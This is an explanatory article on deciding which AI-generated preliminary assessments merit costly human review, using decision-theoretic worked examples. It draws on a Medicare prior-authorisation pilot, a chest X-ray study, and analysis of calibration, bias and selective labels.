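# When people should review AI-generated assessments: allocating costly human review when AI advice is noisy or biased

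## What is an AI-generated preliminary assessment, and what choices does it leave to people?

An AI-generated preliminary assessment is an AI system's judgement of a case, made before the final decision, that a person may check. It can be a risk score, a draft grade, a likely diagnosis or a recommendation to approve or refuse. People rarely have time to check every assessment, so an organisation that uses them must decide which ones people will review, and how.

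Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, has been testing such an arrangement since 1 January 2026. Under a pilot called WISeR, patients in six states need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private technology companies handle the requests (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, 2026). The companies use AI to review a request and issue an initial decision, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If that decision is a refusal, a licensed clinician must examine the request before the refusal stands, according to *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

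Approvals can be faster. Humata, which holds the Oklahoma contract, says its software approves requests that meet the criteria, never automatically denies a request and leaves complex cases to people, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*. Even an approval is provisional. CMS's notice of the pilot, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), defines it as "a preliminary finding" that a later claim likely meets Medicare's requirements.

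So the pilot's rule for allocating clinicians' time is to have them review the refusals. That makes sense if people fear wrongful refusals most. Whether it is the best use of clinicians' time depends on how often the software wrongly refuses and wrongly approves, and on how serious each kind of error is.

A review is a costly human examination, of all or part of a case, that may change the decision, so a clinician who signs off on an AI assessment without examining any of the case has not reviewed it.

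A review might catch two kinds of error. Noise varies from case to case with no consistent direction, while bias has a consistent direction across all cases or within an identifiable group of them. If software that reads scanned medical records occasionally misreads a digit, some requests will look stronger than they are and others weaker, which is noise. If the software skips handwritten notes, and those notes usually hold the evidence in the patient's favour, requests from clinics that still write by hand will tend to look too weak, which is bias. Nobody can tell from a single wrong assessment whether noise or bias produced it.

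People have reason to look for bias towards refusal in Medicare's pilot, because the companies can earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim. Hanson reported that in March 2026 CMS wrote to the contractor for Washington state about "denial patterns that raise questions". The letters do not show that patients lost necessary care. Bias in software also spreads more widely than one clerk's mistakes. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Humans Step In?* that AI errors are correlated across cases, so an unexamined failure can recur many times.

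Many assessments are probabilities, and the usual standard for a probability is calibration. Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 turn out positive. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, write the condition as Pr(ω = 1 | θ) = θ, where θ is the AI system's score and ω is the truth, 1 if the case is positive and 0 if not.

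Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. If 12% of all applications to an office are ineligible, a program that gives every application a score of 0.12 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish eligible applications from ineligible ones. Calibration also depends on how cases are grouped, and Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) include this dependence in their definition in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. Suppose half the applications with a score of 0.3 come by post and half come online, and 40% of the postal ones and 20% of the online ones are ineligible. The score is correct for the two groups combined, since 30% are ineligible, but it is biased within each group. It is ten percentage points too low for postal applications and ten too high for online ones.

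### Automate, defer or assist

The organisation can handle each case in one of three ways. Automation means acting on the AI assessment without human review. Deferral means having a person decide, here without seeing the assessment. Assistance means showing the person the assessment and letting them decide. Agarwal and colleagues treat designing a human-AI system as choosing among these options for each AI score. For example, a policy might automate cases scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 and send the rest to people. Assistance can show the person the exact score or only a coarse label such as "likely true".

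In machine learning, deferral without disclosure is called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a system that withholds its prediction when showing it may harm the person's judgement, and asks the person to decide on their own. A reviewer who knows the rule can still infer from the missing prediction that the case fell in the range where the designers did not trust it.

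All of these arrangements are in use. Medical imaging can use assistance, where a radiologist may read a scan with the output of a computer-vision system in view. Online content moderation mixes automation and deferral. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that software usually detects the plainly prohibited posts, and the ambiguous ones go to a person who can apply cultural context and common sense. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-labelling workflow where an AI system suggests labels for thousands of documents and people review and correct them. Agarwal and colleagues note that checking public statements and screening résumés have the same yes-or-no form.

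Another possibility is to collect the person's judgement and the AI score separately and combine them with a formula. Agarwal and colleagues exclude this design, partly because a person who knows a formula will process their answer may exaggerate it.

A human review can also cover only part of a case. Tan and colleagues split a scientific manuscript into ten aspects, including its originality, its clarity and the rigour of its evidence. A language model scores all ten, and their method picks a few on which to ask a human reviewer. Medical records, legal briefs and financial filings can be divided in much the same way. However, nobody checks the AI assessment on the remaining aspects, including any on which the model is consistently wrong.

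### Expected loss and the decision threshold

One example is an office that screens applications for a benefit. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) lists eligibility review and lending among the settings where AI advice arrives first and a person then gathers further information at a cost. The numbers for this office are illustrative.

- Approving an ineligible application costs 5.
- Rejecting an eligible application costs 1.
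- A reviewer is right 90% of the time, on eligible and ineligible applications alike.
- A review costs 0.15.
- The AI system gives each application a probability of being ineligible, and those probabilities are calibrated.

A correct decision has a loss of zero. Losses can be measured in hundreds of dollars or any other unit, as long as it is the same throughout. This office treats a wrongful approval as five times as bad as a wrongful rejection, whereas Medicare's clinician rule guards against wrongful refusals. Which error is worse, and by how much, is a policy judgement that cannot be calculated.

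The expected loss of an action is the cost of the error it risks, multiplied by the probability of that error. Consider an application with a score of 0.10:

- approve: 0.10 × 5 = 0.50
- reject: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90

The office should approve, even though one in ten such approvals will be a mistake. As the score rises, approval gets worse and rejection gets better, and at some point the best action changes. That point is the decision threshold. If p is the probability that the application is ineligible, the two expected losses are equal when

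5p = 1 − p, so p = 1/6, or about 0.167.

The office should reject above 1/6 and approve below it. In general, the threshold is the cost of a wrongful rejection divided by the sum of the two costs, here 1/(1 + 5). *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) uses the same formula, which it credits to Pauker and Kassirer, and also gets 1/6 for chest X-rays when a missed condition weighs five times as much as a false alarm.

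An application with a score of 0.20 is four times as likely to be eligible as ineligible. If the office has to decide on the score alone, it should still reject the application, because approval has an expected loss of 1.00 and rejection 0.80. This can look harsh, but the threshold depends only on the costs. A better AI system would not change the threshold, but it would move more scores away from it, towards 0 or 1.

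The remaining piece is what happens to the probability when a reviewer reports. Before the review, the AI score serves as the prior probability. The reviewer's finding turns it into an updated probability, and the rule for doing so is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow by counting. Of 100 applications with a score of 0.10, 10 are ineligible, and the reviewer flags 9 of them. The other 90 are eligible, and the reviewer wrongly flags 9 of those too. So among flagged applications the probability of ineligibility is

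9 / (9 + 9) = 0.50.

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time is right about only half of the applications they flag as ineligible here, because ineligible applications are rare at this score. Half is well above the 1/6 threshold for rejection, so a flag should turn the approval into a rejection. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the probability that the application is ineligible drops to 1/82, about 0.012, and the approval stands. A separate calculation determines whether the chance of a reversal justifies spending 0.15 on the review.

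The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI score, both among eligible applications and among ineligible ones. Nalisnick and colleagues state the same assumption for a standard method of combining a classifier with a human judgement. The assumption can easily fail, for example when the software and the reviewer both misread the same smudged payslip. If their mistakes tend to coincide in this way, the reviewer's agreement with the score is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

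### Complementarity

Complementarity means that people and AI decide better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines it as a yes-or-no property of a human-AI interaction, relative to a particular task and dataset. Suppose the office would lose 0.40 per application with the software alone and 0.35 with reviewers alone. A team that loses 0.38 does better than the software but isn't complementary, because it does worse than the reviewers alone.

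Shah and colleagues argue that a reviewer who knows things the software has no access to doesn't necessarily complement it. Their argument leaves three separate questions: whether the person knows something that the AI assessment leaves out, whether that knowledge would change the decision, and whether the person uses it well.

Residual information is the information about the outcome that a person's judgement adds to the AI assessment. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has looked after a patient for years, compared with a medical AI system that draws on millions of publications and health records. Accuracy is a poor guide to how much residual information someone has. A very accurate clerk who rereads the documents that the software has already processed may add almost nothing, while a less accurate clerk who telephones the applicant's employer may add a good deal.

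A reviewer can add real information without changing the decision. If the reviewer flags an application with a score of 0.02, the updated probability of ineligibility is 0.018/0.116, or about 0.155. That is nearly eight times the original probability but still below 1/6, so the office should approve the application, as it would have without the flag. The decision also depends on the costs of errors. If a wrongful rejection instead costs 5 and a wrongful approval costs 1, the threshold moves to 5/6. A flag on the application with a score of 0.10 still raises the probability to 0.50, but it no longer changes the decision, although the reviewer has learned as much as before. This is why Shah and colleagues hold that complementarity depends on the rewards and the available actions as well as on who can predict what.

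The last question is how reviewers behave. A clerk might find a forged payslip but see a low score and approve anyway. The clerk had information that should have changed the decision, but the office gains nothing from the 0.15 it spent on the review. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated suggestions without enough scrutiny, leads to what Beck and colleagues call undercorrection, where reviewers overlook the AI system's mistakes. Reviewers can also overcorrect by changing suggestions that were right.

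*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses as its benchmark a decision-maker who knows exactly how the truth, their own information and the AI signal are related, and who always picks the best action given all of it. Access to AI could never make that person's decisions worse, because they could always ignore it. So when real people do worse with an AI assessment than without one, in the model the fault lies in how they use it. But the benchmark takes the person's own information as given. In the screening office, gathering that information takes effort, and a reviewer who has already seen a reassuring score may gather less of it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* analyses this situation.

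## When is a review worth its cost?

The screening office can calculate the value of a review before anyone opens the file. This value is the expected loss from acting on the AI score alone minus the expected loss from acting after the reviewer reports. The office should request the review if its value exceeds its cost of 0.15.

Let p be the AI score, the probability that the application is ineligible. Without a review, the office approves below the threshold of 1/6, with an expected loss of 5p, and rejects above it, with an expected loss of 1 − p. With a review, suppose the office rejects whatever the reviewer flags and approves the rest. It then makes a mistake only when the reviewer does, which is one time in ten. The chance of approving an ineligible application is 0.1p, at a cost of 5, and the chance of rejecting an eligible one is 0.1(1 − p), at a cost of 1. So

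expected loss after a review = 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.4p.

Subtracting this from the loss without a review gives the value of review:

- from p = 0.022 to 1/6: 5p − (0.1 + 0.4p) = 4.6p − 0.1
- from p = 1/6 to 0.643: (1 − p) − (0.1 + 0.4p) = 0.9 − 1.4p
- at any other score: zero

The two formulas turn negative outside the range from 0.022 to 0.643, because following the reviewer there would be worse than ignoring them. The office can ignore the reviewer, so the review has zero value there and the office loses only the 0.15.

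| AI score | Action without review | Expected loss without review | Expected loss after review | Value of review | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | approve | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.05 | approve | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| 0.10 | approve | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 1/6 | either | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | reject | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | reject | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
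| 0.70 | reject | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.15 |

Setting each formula equal to 0.15 shows that review pays for scores between about 0.054 and 0.536. An application at 0.05 just misses.

The result in the bottom row holds even though the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the score leaves a 30% chance of error. Of 100 applications with a score of 0.70, the reviewer clears 34, of which 27 are eligible and 7 are not. Approving all 34 would avoid 27 wrongful rejections, which lowers the total loss by 27, but it would also let through 7 ineligible applicants, which raises the loss by 35. Always following the reviewer's finding would therefore increase the office's expected loss on each of these applications from 0.30 to 0.38, before counting the reviewer's pay.

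If the screening office copied Medicare's rule of reviewing the refusals, nobody would review the approvals between 0.054 and 1/6, where review is worthwhile, and clerks would spend time on refusals above 0.536, where it isn't. The rule also fits poorly when wrongful refusals are the worse error, as they may be for Medicare. Reversing the office's two costs moves the threshold to 5/6, and review is then worthwhile between 0.464 and 0.946. That range includes many approvals and excludes the surest refusals. An agency may want a person to review every refusal for reasons of law or fairness, but these costs don't justify doing so.

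### An old calculation

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) set out the general version of this problem, in which someone must choose an action and can first gather more evidence at a cost. They call the expected improvement in the decision the "expected value of sample information", and that value minus the cost of the evidence the "expected net gain of sampling".

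The subtraction only makes sense if both quantities are in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug, who might measure both the benefit of the right choice and the cost of further trials in patients cured. For the screening office, a review cost of 0.15 implies that preventing one wrongful rejection is worth six or seven reviews. Someone has to make that judgement, because it can't be worked out from the office's accounts.

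Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, reached the same idea in his 1966 article "Information Value Theory" (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. No real inquiry into that quantity is worth more than the highest fee anyone should pay the clairvoyant.

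An office can use this limit before it knows anything about its reviewers. A reviewer who is always right would remove the whole expected loss, which is 5p for an approval and 1 − p for a rejection. At scores below 0.03 or above 0.85, that loss is less than the review cost of 0.15, so no reviewer could justify the cost. Once the office learns how accurate its reviewers are, it can narrow the range of scores worth reviewing, in this example to between 0.054 and 0.536.

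Doctors have the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for this decision. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. The screening office's two thresholds are 0.054 and 0.536, with rejection in place of treatment.

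*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a National Academies Press chapter that teaches this method to physicians, gives an example of a test that fails the condition. A patient with typical angina, a chest pain closely linked to exertion, has a 0.90 probability of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises the probability to 0.98, and a normal one lowers it to 0.76. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 0.76, so they would treat the patient whatever the result.

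### Uncertainty and distance to the threshold

The AI system's uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases the screening office should review. A review at a score of 0.5, where the system is least sure, is worth 0.20, while one at 1/6 is worth 0.67, more than three times as much. Even at 0.10, where the software estimates a 90% chance that the applicant is eligible, a review is worth 0.36.

At a score of 0.5, the office is unsure whether an applicant is eligible but has little doubt that it should reject, because rejecting has an expected loss of 0.50 and approving has one of 2.50. Of 100 such applications, the reviewer clears 50. Approving those 50 avoids 45 wrongful rejections but lets in 5 ineligible applicants, who add a loss of 25, so the 100 reviews reduce the total loss by 20. At a score of 1/6, the two actions have the same expected loss before review, so the office has no reason to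 stick with either one once the reviewer reports.

When both errors are equally harmful, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/2, so the cases closest to the threshold are also the most uncertain. As the harms become unequal, the threshold moves away from 1/2. The National Academies Press chapter recommends testing both when the probability of disease is intermediate and when it is close to the treatment threshold, as though these usually went together. Yet it also reports that many physicians would give anticoagulants for a suspected clot in the lung at a probability of only 5 to 10% if the patient was allergic to the contrast agent used in the definitive test. A patient at 50% is so far above that threshold that a modestly informative test would not change the treatment.

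The 1966 article that Howard and Matheson reprint gives an example of the same thing. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. The rival's bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost but 27 times as valuable to know. If the company knows the rival's bid, it can bid just below it, or stay out when that bid is too low. If it knows only its own cost, it can adjust its bid a little but still doesn't know whether it will win.

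Distance to the threshold is therefore a better first guide than uncertainty, though a rough one, and it requires only the AI score and the costs of the two errors. In the screening office, the value of review falls more than three times as fast below the threshold of 1/6 as above it. A score of 0.06 is closer to the threshold than a score of 0.35, but a review is worth 0.18 at 0.06 and 0.41 at 0.35. Ranking by distance therefore puts these two scores in the wrong order, although ranking by uncertainty happens to order them correctly.

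### Boundary regret

Shah and colleagues rewrite the value of review in a form that an organisation can estimate case by case from past reviews. They define boundary regret as the extra expected loss if, after the reviewer reports, the organisation still takes the action it would have taken on the AI score alone instead of the best action given the report.

The office would approve an application with a score of 0.10 based on the score alone. If the reviewer flags it, the score rises to 0.50. Approving then has an expected loss of 2.50 and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.50, so the boundary regret is the difference, 2.00. If the reviewer clears the application, approving is still best and the boundary regret is zero.

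Their theorem is that the value of consulting a person equals the expected boundary regret, averaged over what the person might say. The proof has three steps, which the same application can illustrate:

1. The updated probabilities average back to the original one. The reviewer flags 18 in 100 applications at this score, leaving them at 0.50, and clears the other 82, leaving them at 1/82. That makes 9 + 1 = 10 ineligible applications in 100, as before.
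2. It follows that hearing the reviewer doesn't change the average loss of any action the office has fixed in advance. If the office is going to approve regardless, its expected loss is 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 before the review. Afterwards it is 18% of 2.50 plus 82% of 5/82, which is again 0.50.
3. The value of review is the loss of approving on the score alone minus the average loss of the best action after the report. By step 2, the first of these can give way to the average loss of approving after the report. What is left is an average, over the possible reports, of the loss from keeping the approval minus the loss from the best action, which is the boundary regret. Here it is 18% of 2.00 plus 82% of zero, or 0.36, the same as 4.6p − 0.1.

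The theorem holds for any finite number of possible actions, and Shah and colleagues checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. They present it as a form of a classical result. Raiffa and Schlaifer had already defined the same quantity as the "conditional value of sample information" and noted that it is zero when the evidence leaves the original choice unchanged. Using this quantity to score individual cases and reviewers is new.

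The theorem also gives the general condition under which a judgement is informative but worth nothing, like the flag on the application at 0.02. Boundary regret is never negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero for every report the reviewer might make. This happens when no report would move the probability across the threshold. At a score of 0.70, the probability of ineligibility falls to 0.21 if the reviewer finds nothing wrong and rises to 0.95 if the reviewer flags the application. The office learns a lot about the applicant from either report, but it rejects the application either way because the probability stays above 1/6.

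The usual measures of how informative a judgement is don't capture this. Log loss, for example, penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In the screening office, a review lowers the expected log loss by 0.37 at a score of 0.5, by 0.32 at 0.70 and by 0.22 at 1/6, but the values of review at those scores are 0.20, zero and 0.67. Someone who sent reviewers wherever they would learn most by this measure would have them review the application at 0.70 before the one at 1/6.

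Shah and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which one action was so safe that it remained the best choice whatever the human judgement was. The judgements improved log loss by 0.595 on average, more than in a second simulation where they often changed the best action. Yet their value for the decision was zero in all 10,000 test cases, and the method for estimating boundary regret correctly gave zero for each one.

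### A test on chest X-rays

Shah and colleagues tested whether this matters with real readers, using 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had each judged whether five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, were present in each image. A neural network gave its own probability for each condition. For each of the 25 combinations of a radiologist and a condition, the researchers used 30% of the images to adjust the network's probabilities and the remaining 350 or so for the test. They counted a condition as present if at least three of the other four radiologists had reported it.

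Then they applied three cost structures to the same data: equal costs for the two errors, a missed condition five times as bad as a false alarm, and the reverse. These give thresholds of 1/2, 1/6 and 5/6, respectively. For each combination, they ranked the images by how much the radiologist's judgement improved the forecast in log loss, ranked them again by boundary regret, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The average correlation was +0.477 with equal costs, −0.051 when misses were worse and −0.112 when false alarms were worse.

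With equal costs, the most informative reviews also tended to improve decisions in all 25 combinations. This link disappeared when the threshold was 5/6. The radiologists knew as much as before, but the network seldom gave probabilities above that threshold, and a radiologist's opinion seldom moved the estimate across it. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the boundary regret was zero for every image. Even among the 10% of images on which radiologist and network disagreed most, 97.4% had no boundary regret, compared with 11.2% under equal costs.

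The correlation of −0.112 should be treated cautiously because it comes from only seven combinations. The middle correlation is not very stable either. When the researchers repeated the analysis with six versions of the network and eight radiologists, 240 combinations in all, the correlations were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056, so their order stayed the same but the middle one changed sign. It seems safest to conclude that informativeness is a fair guide to the value of review when the threshold lies where many of the scores are, but a bad one otherwise.

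The next experiment compared rules for choosing which images a radiologist should review. Each rule ranked the images using only information available before the review, and the radiologist's judgement was then used for the top 5, 10, 20 or 50%. The gain is the average improvement per image over using the network alone. The table shows the results for a review budget of 10%. "Residual expertise" means choosing the images where the radiologist's judgement is expected to improve the forecast most, regardless of the costs of errors.

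| Rule for choosing images | Equal costs | Missed condition five times as bad | False alarm five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.003 |
| Distance to the threshold | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| Uncertainty of the network | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| Residual expertise | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| Random choice | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

Under equal costs, a gain of 0.088 means that 100 reviews per 1,000 images produce 88 more correct decisions. Distance and uncertainty tie in that column because they produce the same ranking when the threshold is 1/2. Choosing by residual expertise did only slightly better than choosing at random. The boundary-regret rule beat distance to the threshold in 24 of the 25 combinations and tied in the other. Unlike distance, it used an estimate of how the radiologist would respond, so it could pick the images near the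 threshold where the radiologist was likely to improve the decision.

That advantage mostly vanished under the other two cost structures. When misses were worse, the boundary-regret rule and the distance rule tied in 22 of the 25 combinations at this budget, and the distance rule was very slightly ahead at a budget of 50%. In the larger analysis, though, boundary regret did better under this cost structure, with a gain of 0.083 against 0.067 for distance. When false alarms were worse, hardly any reviews improved a decision, so a good rule could gain almost nothing.

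On the original 25 combinations, ranking by distance was clearly better than ranking by uncertainty when misses were worse than false alarms, 0.097 against 0.077. Across all 240, the evidence for distance was weaker. The two were about level at small budgets, with uncertainty at 0.069 for a 10% budget, and distance did better only when radiologists reviewed half the images. Part of the reason may be that review is not equally valuable on both sides of a low threshold, so ranking by distance gives too much priority to the scores below it.

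Distance to the threshold looks like a sensible starting point for an organisation with no record of its reviewers' past judgements. Estimating boundary regret requires cases that record the AI score, the reviewer's opinion and the truth, and each estimate in this experiment used 280 such cases. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. Another approach is to use a system that learns from such records when to hand a case to a person.

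Two features of the experiment probably make human review look more valuable than it usually is. First, the network was weak. Even random reviews under equal costs corrected a net four decisions in ten or so, which means the network must have been wrong on roughly 40% of the images. A strong AI system leaves much less to correct. Shah and colleagues found this when they compared highly accurate image classifiers with 50 people labelling everyday pictures. The correlation under equal costs was only +0.015, and even the sharpest disagreements almost never justified a different decision. Second, the reviews were judged against the opinions of other radiologists, so if all five tended to miss the same faint sign, the miss counted as correct.

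### What the calculation takes for granted

The value of a review depends on which actions are available. An office that can only approve or reject gains nothing from a review at a score of 0.02, since it would approve even after a flag. Suppose it could also telephone the employer and settle the question for certain, at a cost of 0.50. After a flag, approving has an expected loss of 0.78, so calling becomes the best action. The review is then worth 0.03, still far less than its cost of 0.15. Adding an intermediate action tends to create new thresholds, and so new scores at which a review can change the decision.

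Choosing which cases to review also requires knowing how bad each kind of error is, and a wrong estimate sends reviewers to the wrong cases. Shah and colleagues tried choosing X-rays as if both kinds of error were equally bad, when a missed condition was in fact five times worse. At budgets of up to 20%, this selected none of the images that the correct weights would have selected. At a 10% budget, the results were worse in 20 of the 25 combinations and better in one. People who disagree about how bad a wrongful rejection is will therefore disagree about which files to review, and data on the reviewers can't resolve that. The researchers also warn that such a rule can take review away from whole groups whose scores lie far from the threshold, and they recommend checking which groups lose it.

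The probabilities also have to be right. If the software gives a score of 0.03 to applications whose true probability of ineligibility is 0.10, the office will skip reviews worth 0.36 each. The reviewer's accuracy, which the office's formulas set at 90% for every score, has to be right too. National Academies Press cautions that a medical test may be less likely to detect a disease when its probability is low, because the disease is then often at an early stage. Similarly, ineligible applications that get low scores may be well disguised. If the reviewer catches only 60% of them at a score of 0.10, the value of review drops from 0.36 to 0.21.

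Finally, the calculation assumes that somebody acts on what the review finds. Boundary regret is an upper limit on the benefit, and in the X-ray study the researchers' own formula made the final decision after each review, so no radiologist could fail to act on a finding. Suppose that when the screening clerks find a reason to overturn the software's decision, they let it stand half the time, at random. Every value in the office's table then halves. Reviews would be worthwhile only for scores between about 0.087 and 0.429, so an application at 0.50, previously just worth reviewing, would no longer qualify.

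## What changes when the assessments are biased, and how can the bias be found?

The calculations so far assumed that the screening office's AI scores were calibrated. Suppose instead that the software makes every application look safer than it is. It reports a probability of 0.02 that an application is ineligible, but the log-odds for that figure are too low by 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a convenient scale for bias because a shift of any size still leaves the probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0.02 means odds of 1 to 49. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so the true probability is about 0.053.

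If the office takes the score at face value, it calculates that reviewing this application is worth nothing. At the true probability, the formula for the value of review gives 4.6 × 0.053 − 0.1, or about 0.14. That is just under the review's cost of 0.15, so skipping this review does no harm. But every application with a slightly higher reported score, between about 0.021 and 0.054, deserves a review and doesn't get one. Reviewers also spend time on applications with reported scores between 0.30 and 0.54, where the true probability is too high for a review to be worth its cost.

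Opening the file doesn't solve the problem either. If a reviewer flags the application, an office that trusts the score of 0.02 still approves it, although the correct updated probability is about 0.33, well above the threshold of 1/6. A biased score therefore makes reviewers less likely to open the files that would expose the bias, and it also leads the office to dismiss what they find.

### Four kinds of bias

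The office does not need reviewers to correct a known, constant bias. If it knows that every score is too low by 1 in log-odds, it can add 1 to each. For the same reason, a constant gap between AI and human ratings of one part of a case does not justify having people check that part, as a later section explains.

Bias that differs between groups is just as easy to correct if the office knows which group each application belongs to and how large the bias is in each. Otherwise, the scores can look accurate overall while being wrong for each group. For example, reviewing an application with a score of 0.05 is worth 0.13, slightly less than the review costs. Suppose half the applications with this score came by post and are ineligible 8% of the time, and the other half came online and are ineligible 2% of the time. A review is then worth 0.27 for a postal application and nothing for an online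 one. The office should review all the postal applications and none of the online ones, but if it relies on the score alone, it will review neither group.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes the same risk in medicine. Researchers who want to know how much more common an enlarged heart is after age 40 could have a model read the chest X-rays. Existing models have probably learned mostly from older patients, so they may misread younger patients' X-rays more often. These errors can distort the comparison even when overall accuracy is high.

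Overconfidence means that low scores are too low and high scores are too high. Suppose the true log-odds are only half of what the software reports. A score of 0.02 then corresponds to a true probability of 0.125, and a score of 0.98 to 0.875. If the two scores are equally common, the average score and the true rate are both 0.50, so an office that compares only averages will find nothing wrong. Yet a review at a score of 0.02 is worth 0.48, more than three times its cost. Once the office knows the factor, it can again correct the scores easily, this time by halving the log-odds.

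In the remaining case, the office does not know whether its scores are biased. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its log-odds are too low by 1 and a 90% chance that they are right. An application with a score of 0.04 then has a true probability of either 0.102 or 0.04, and the weighted average is 0.046. A review is worth 0.11, which is less than it costs, so the office reviews none of these applications and never learns whether their scores are too low.

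But that calculation counts only a review's effect on the application being reviewed. If 10,000 applications arrive with this score and the office discovers the bias, it can review the rest at a net gain of about 0.22 each. To check for bias, it could telephone the employers of 200 applicants. Each call settles a case for certain and costs 0.50, so the audit costs 100. The office would find about 8 ineligible applicants if the scores are right and about 20 if they are biased, which is usually enough to tell the difference. With a 10% chance of bias, the expected gain from the remaining applications is 10% of 0.22 × 9,800, or a little over 210. That is more than the audit costs, although no single call would be worth making for its own application alone.

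### Why shared errors don't average out

If an assessment has a bias of b and noise with a standard deviation of s, the typical error in the average of N assessments is

√(b² + s²/N).

If the bias is 3 percentage points and the noise is 30, the typical error is 4.2 points with 100 cases and 3.0 with 10,000. With a million cases, it would still be 3.0.

Human biases partly cancel because they differ from person to person. If each of 20 clerks independently leans towards approval or refusal by about 5 points, the office as a whole will be off by only about 1 point. If one program with a 5-point lean assesses every file instead, the office will be off by the full 5 points.

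Adding more AI systems may not help much if they share a bias. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The six often disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. Yet all six gave lower average ratings to the same papers when a statement in the paper credited AI with all the work. Averaging the six ratings would reduce the noise but would not remove this penalty.

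The same repetition makes bias easier to find. Because the software treats similar files alike, reviewing a few hundred well-chosen files can reveal a lot about the other 10,000.

### Learning only from the cases people open

The screening office could look for bias in its own records by comparing the scores of reviewed applications with what the reviewers found. But under its rule, reviewers check only applications scored between 0.054 and 0.536, so nobody learns the truth about an application scored 0.02. This difficulty takes its name from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which calls labels selective when earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. The paper's example is bail, where a defendant can fail to return to court only if a judge has released them.

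The office can use the files it reviews to estimate the bias. If the log-odds are too low by 1 at every score, about 23% of reviewed applications with a score of 0.10 will turn out to be ineligible, and the office can then add 1 to the log-odds of the files it didn't review. This correction assumes that the bias is the same at 0.02 as at 0.10. If some low scores are too low for a separate reason, such as a well-forged payslip, the office won't be able to detect that from the reviewed files.

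Letting clerks open whatever looks odd can make the records more misleading. Suppose they open 50 of 5,000 files with a score of 0.02 and find 10 ineligible applicants. Either the software is badly wrong or the clerks are good at spotting trouble, and the records fit both explanations. Statisticians often correct for unrepresentative samples by giving extra weight to the kinds of case that are scarce in them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these standard adjustments often fail here, even when the records include everything the decision-makers knew. This can happen, for example, when decision-makers always treat some kind of case alike. If clerks never open files with scores below 0.054, the records contain no opened files in that range to give extra weight to.

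Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) partly solved the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They had records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City and trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court if released. They couldn't compare its predictions directly with the judges' decisions, because they didn't know what the jailed defendants would have done if released. However, cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges release many people whom the strict ones would have jailed, and those people's outcomes are on record.

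The researchers could therefore start from the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and ask whom to jail next. The stricter judges had jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Selecting defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3%. *The Selective Labels Problem* develops a similar method called contraction.

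This method can show the effect of jailing more people, but not of releasing those whom even the lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate the outcomes for that group from those of similar defendants whom judges had released. In the screening office, the method would work only if some clerks reviewed low-scoring files that others skipped, and if files went to clerks roughly at random.

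### How a person can fail to learn that a machine is better

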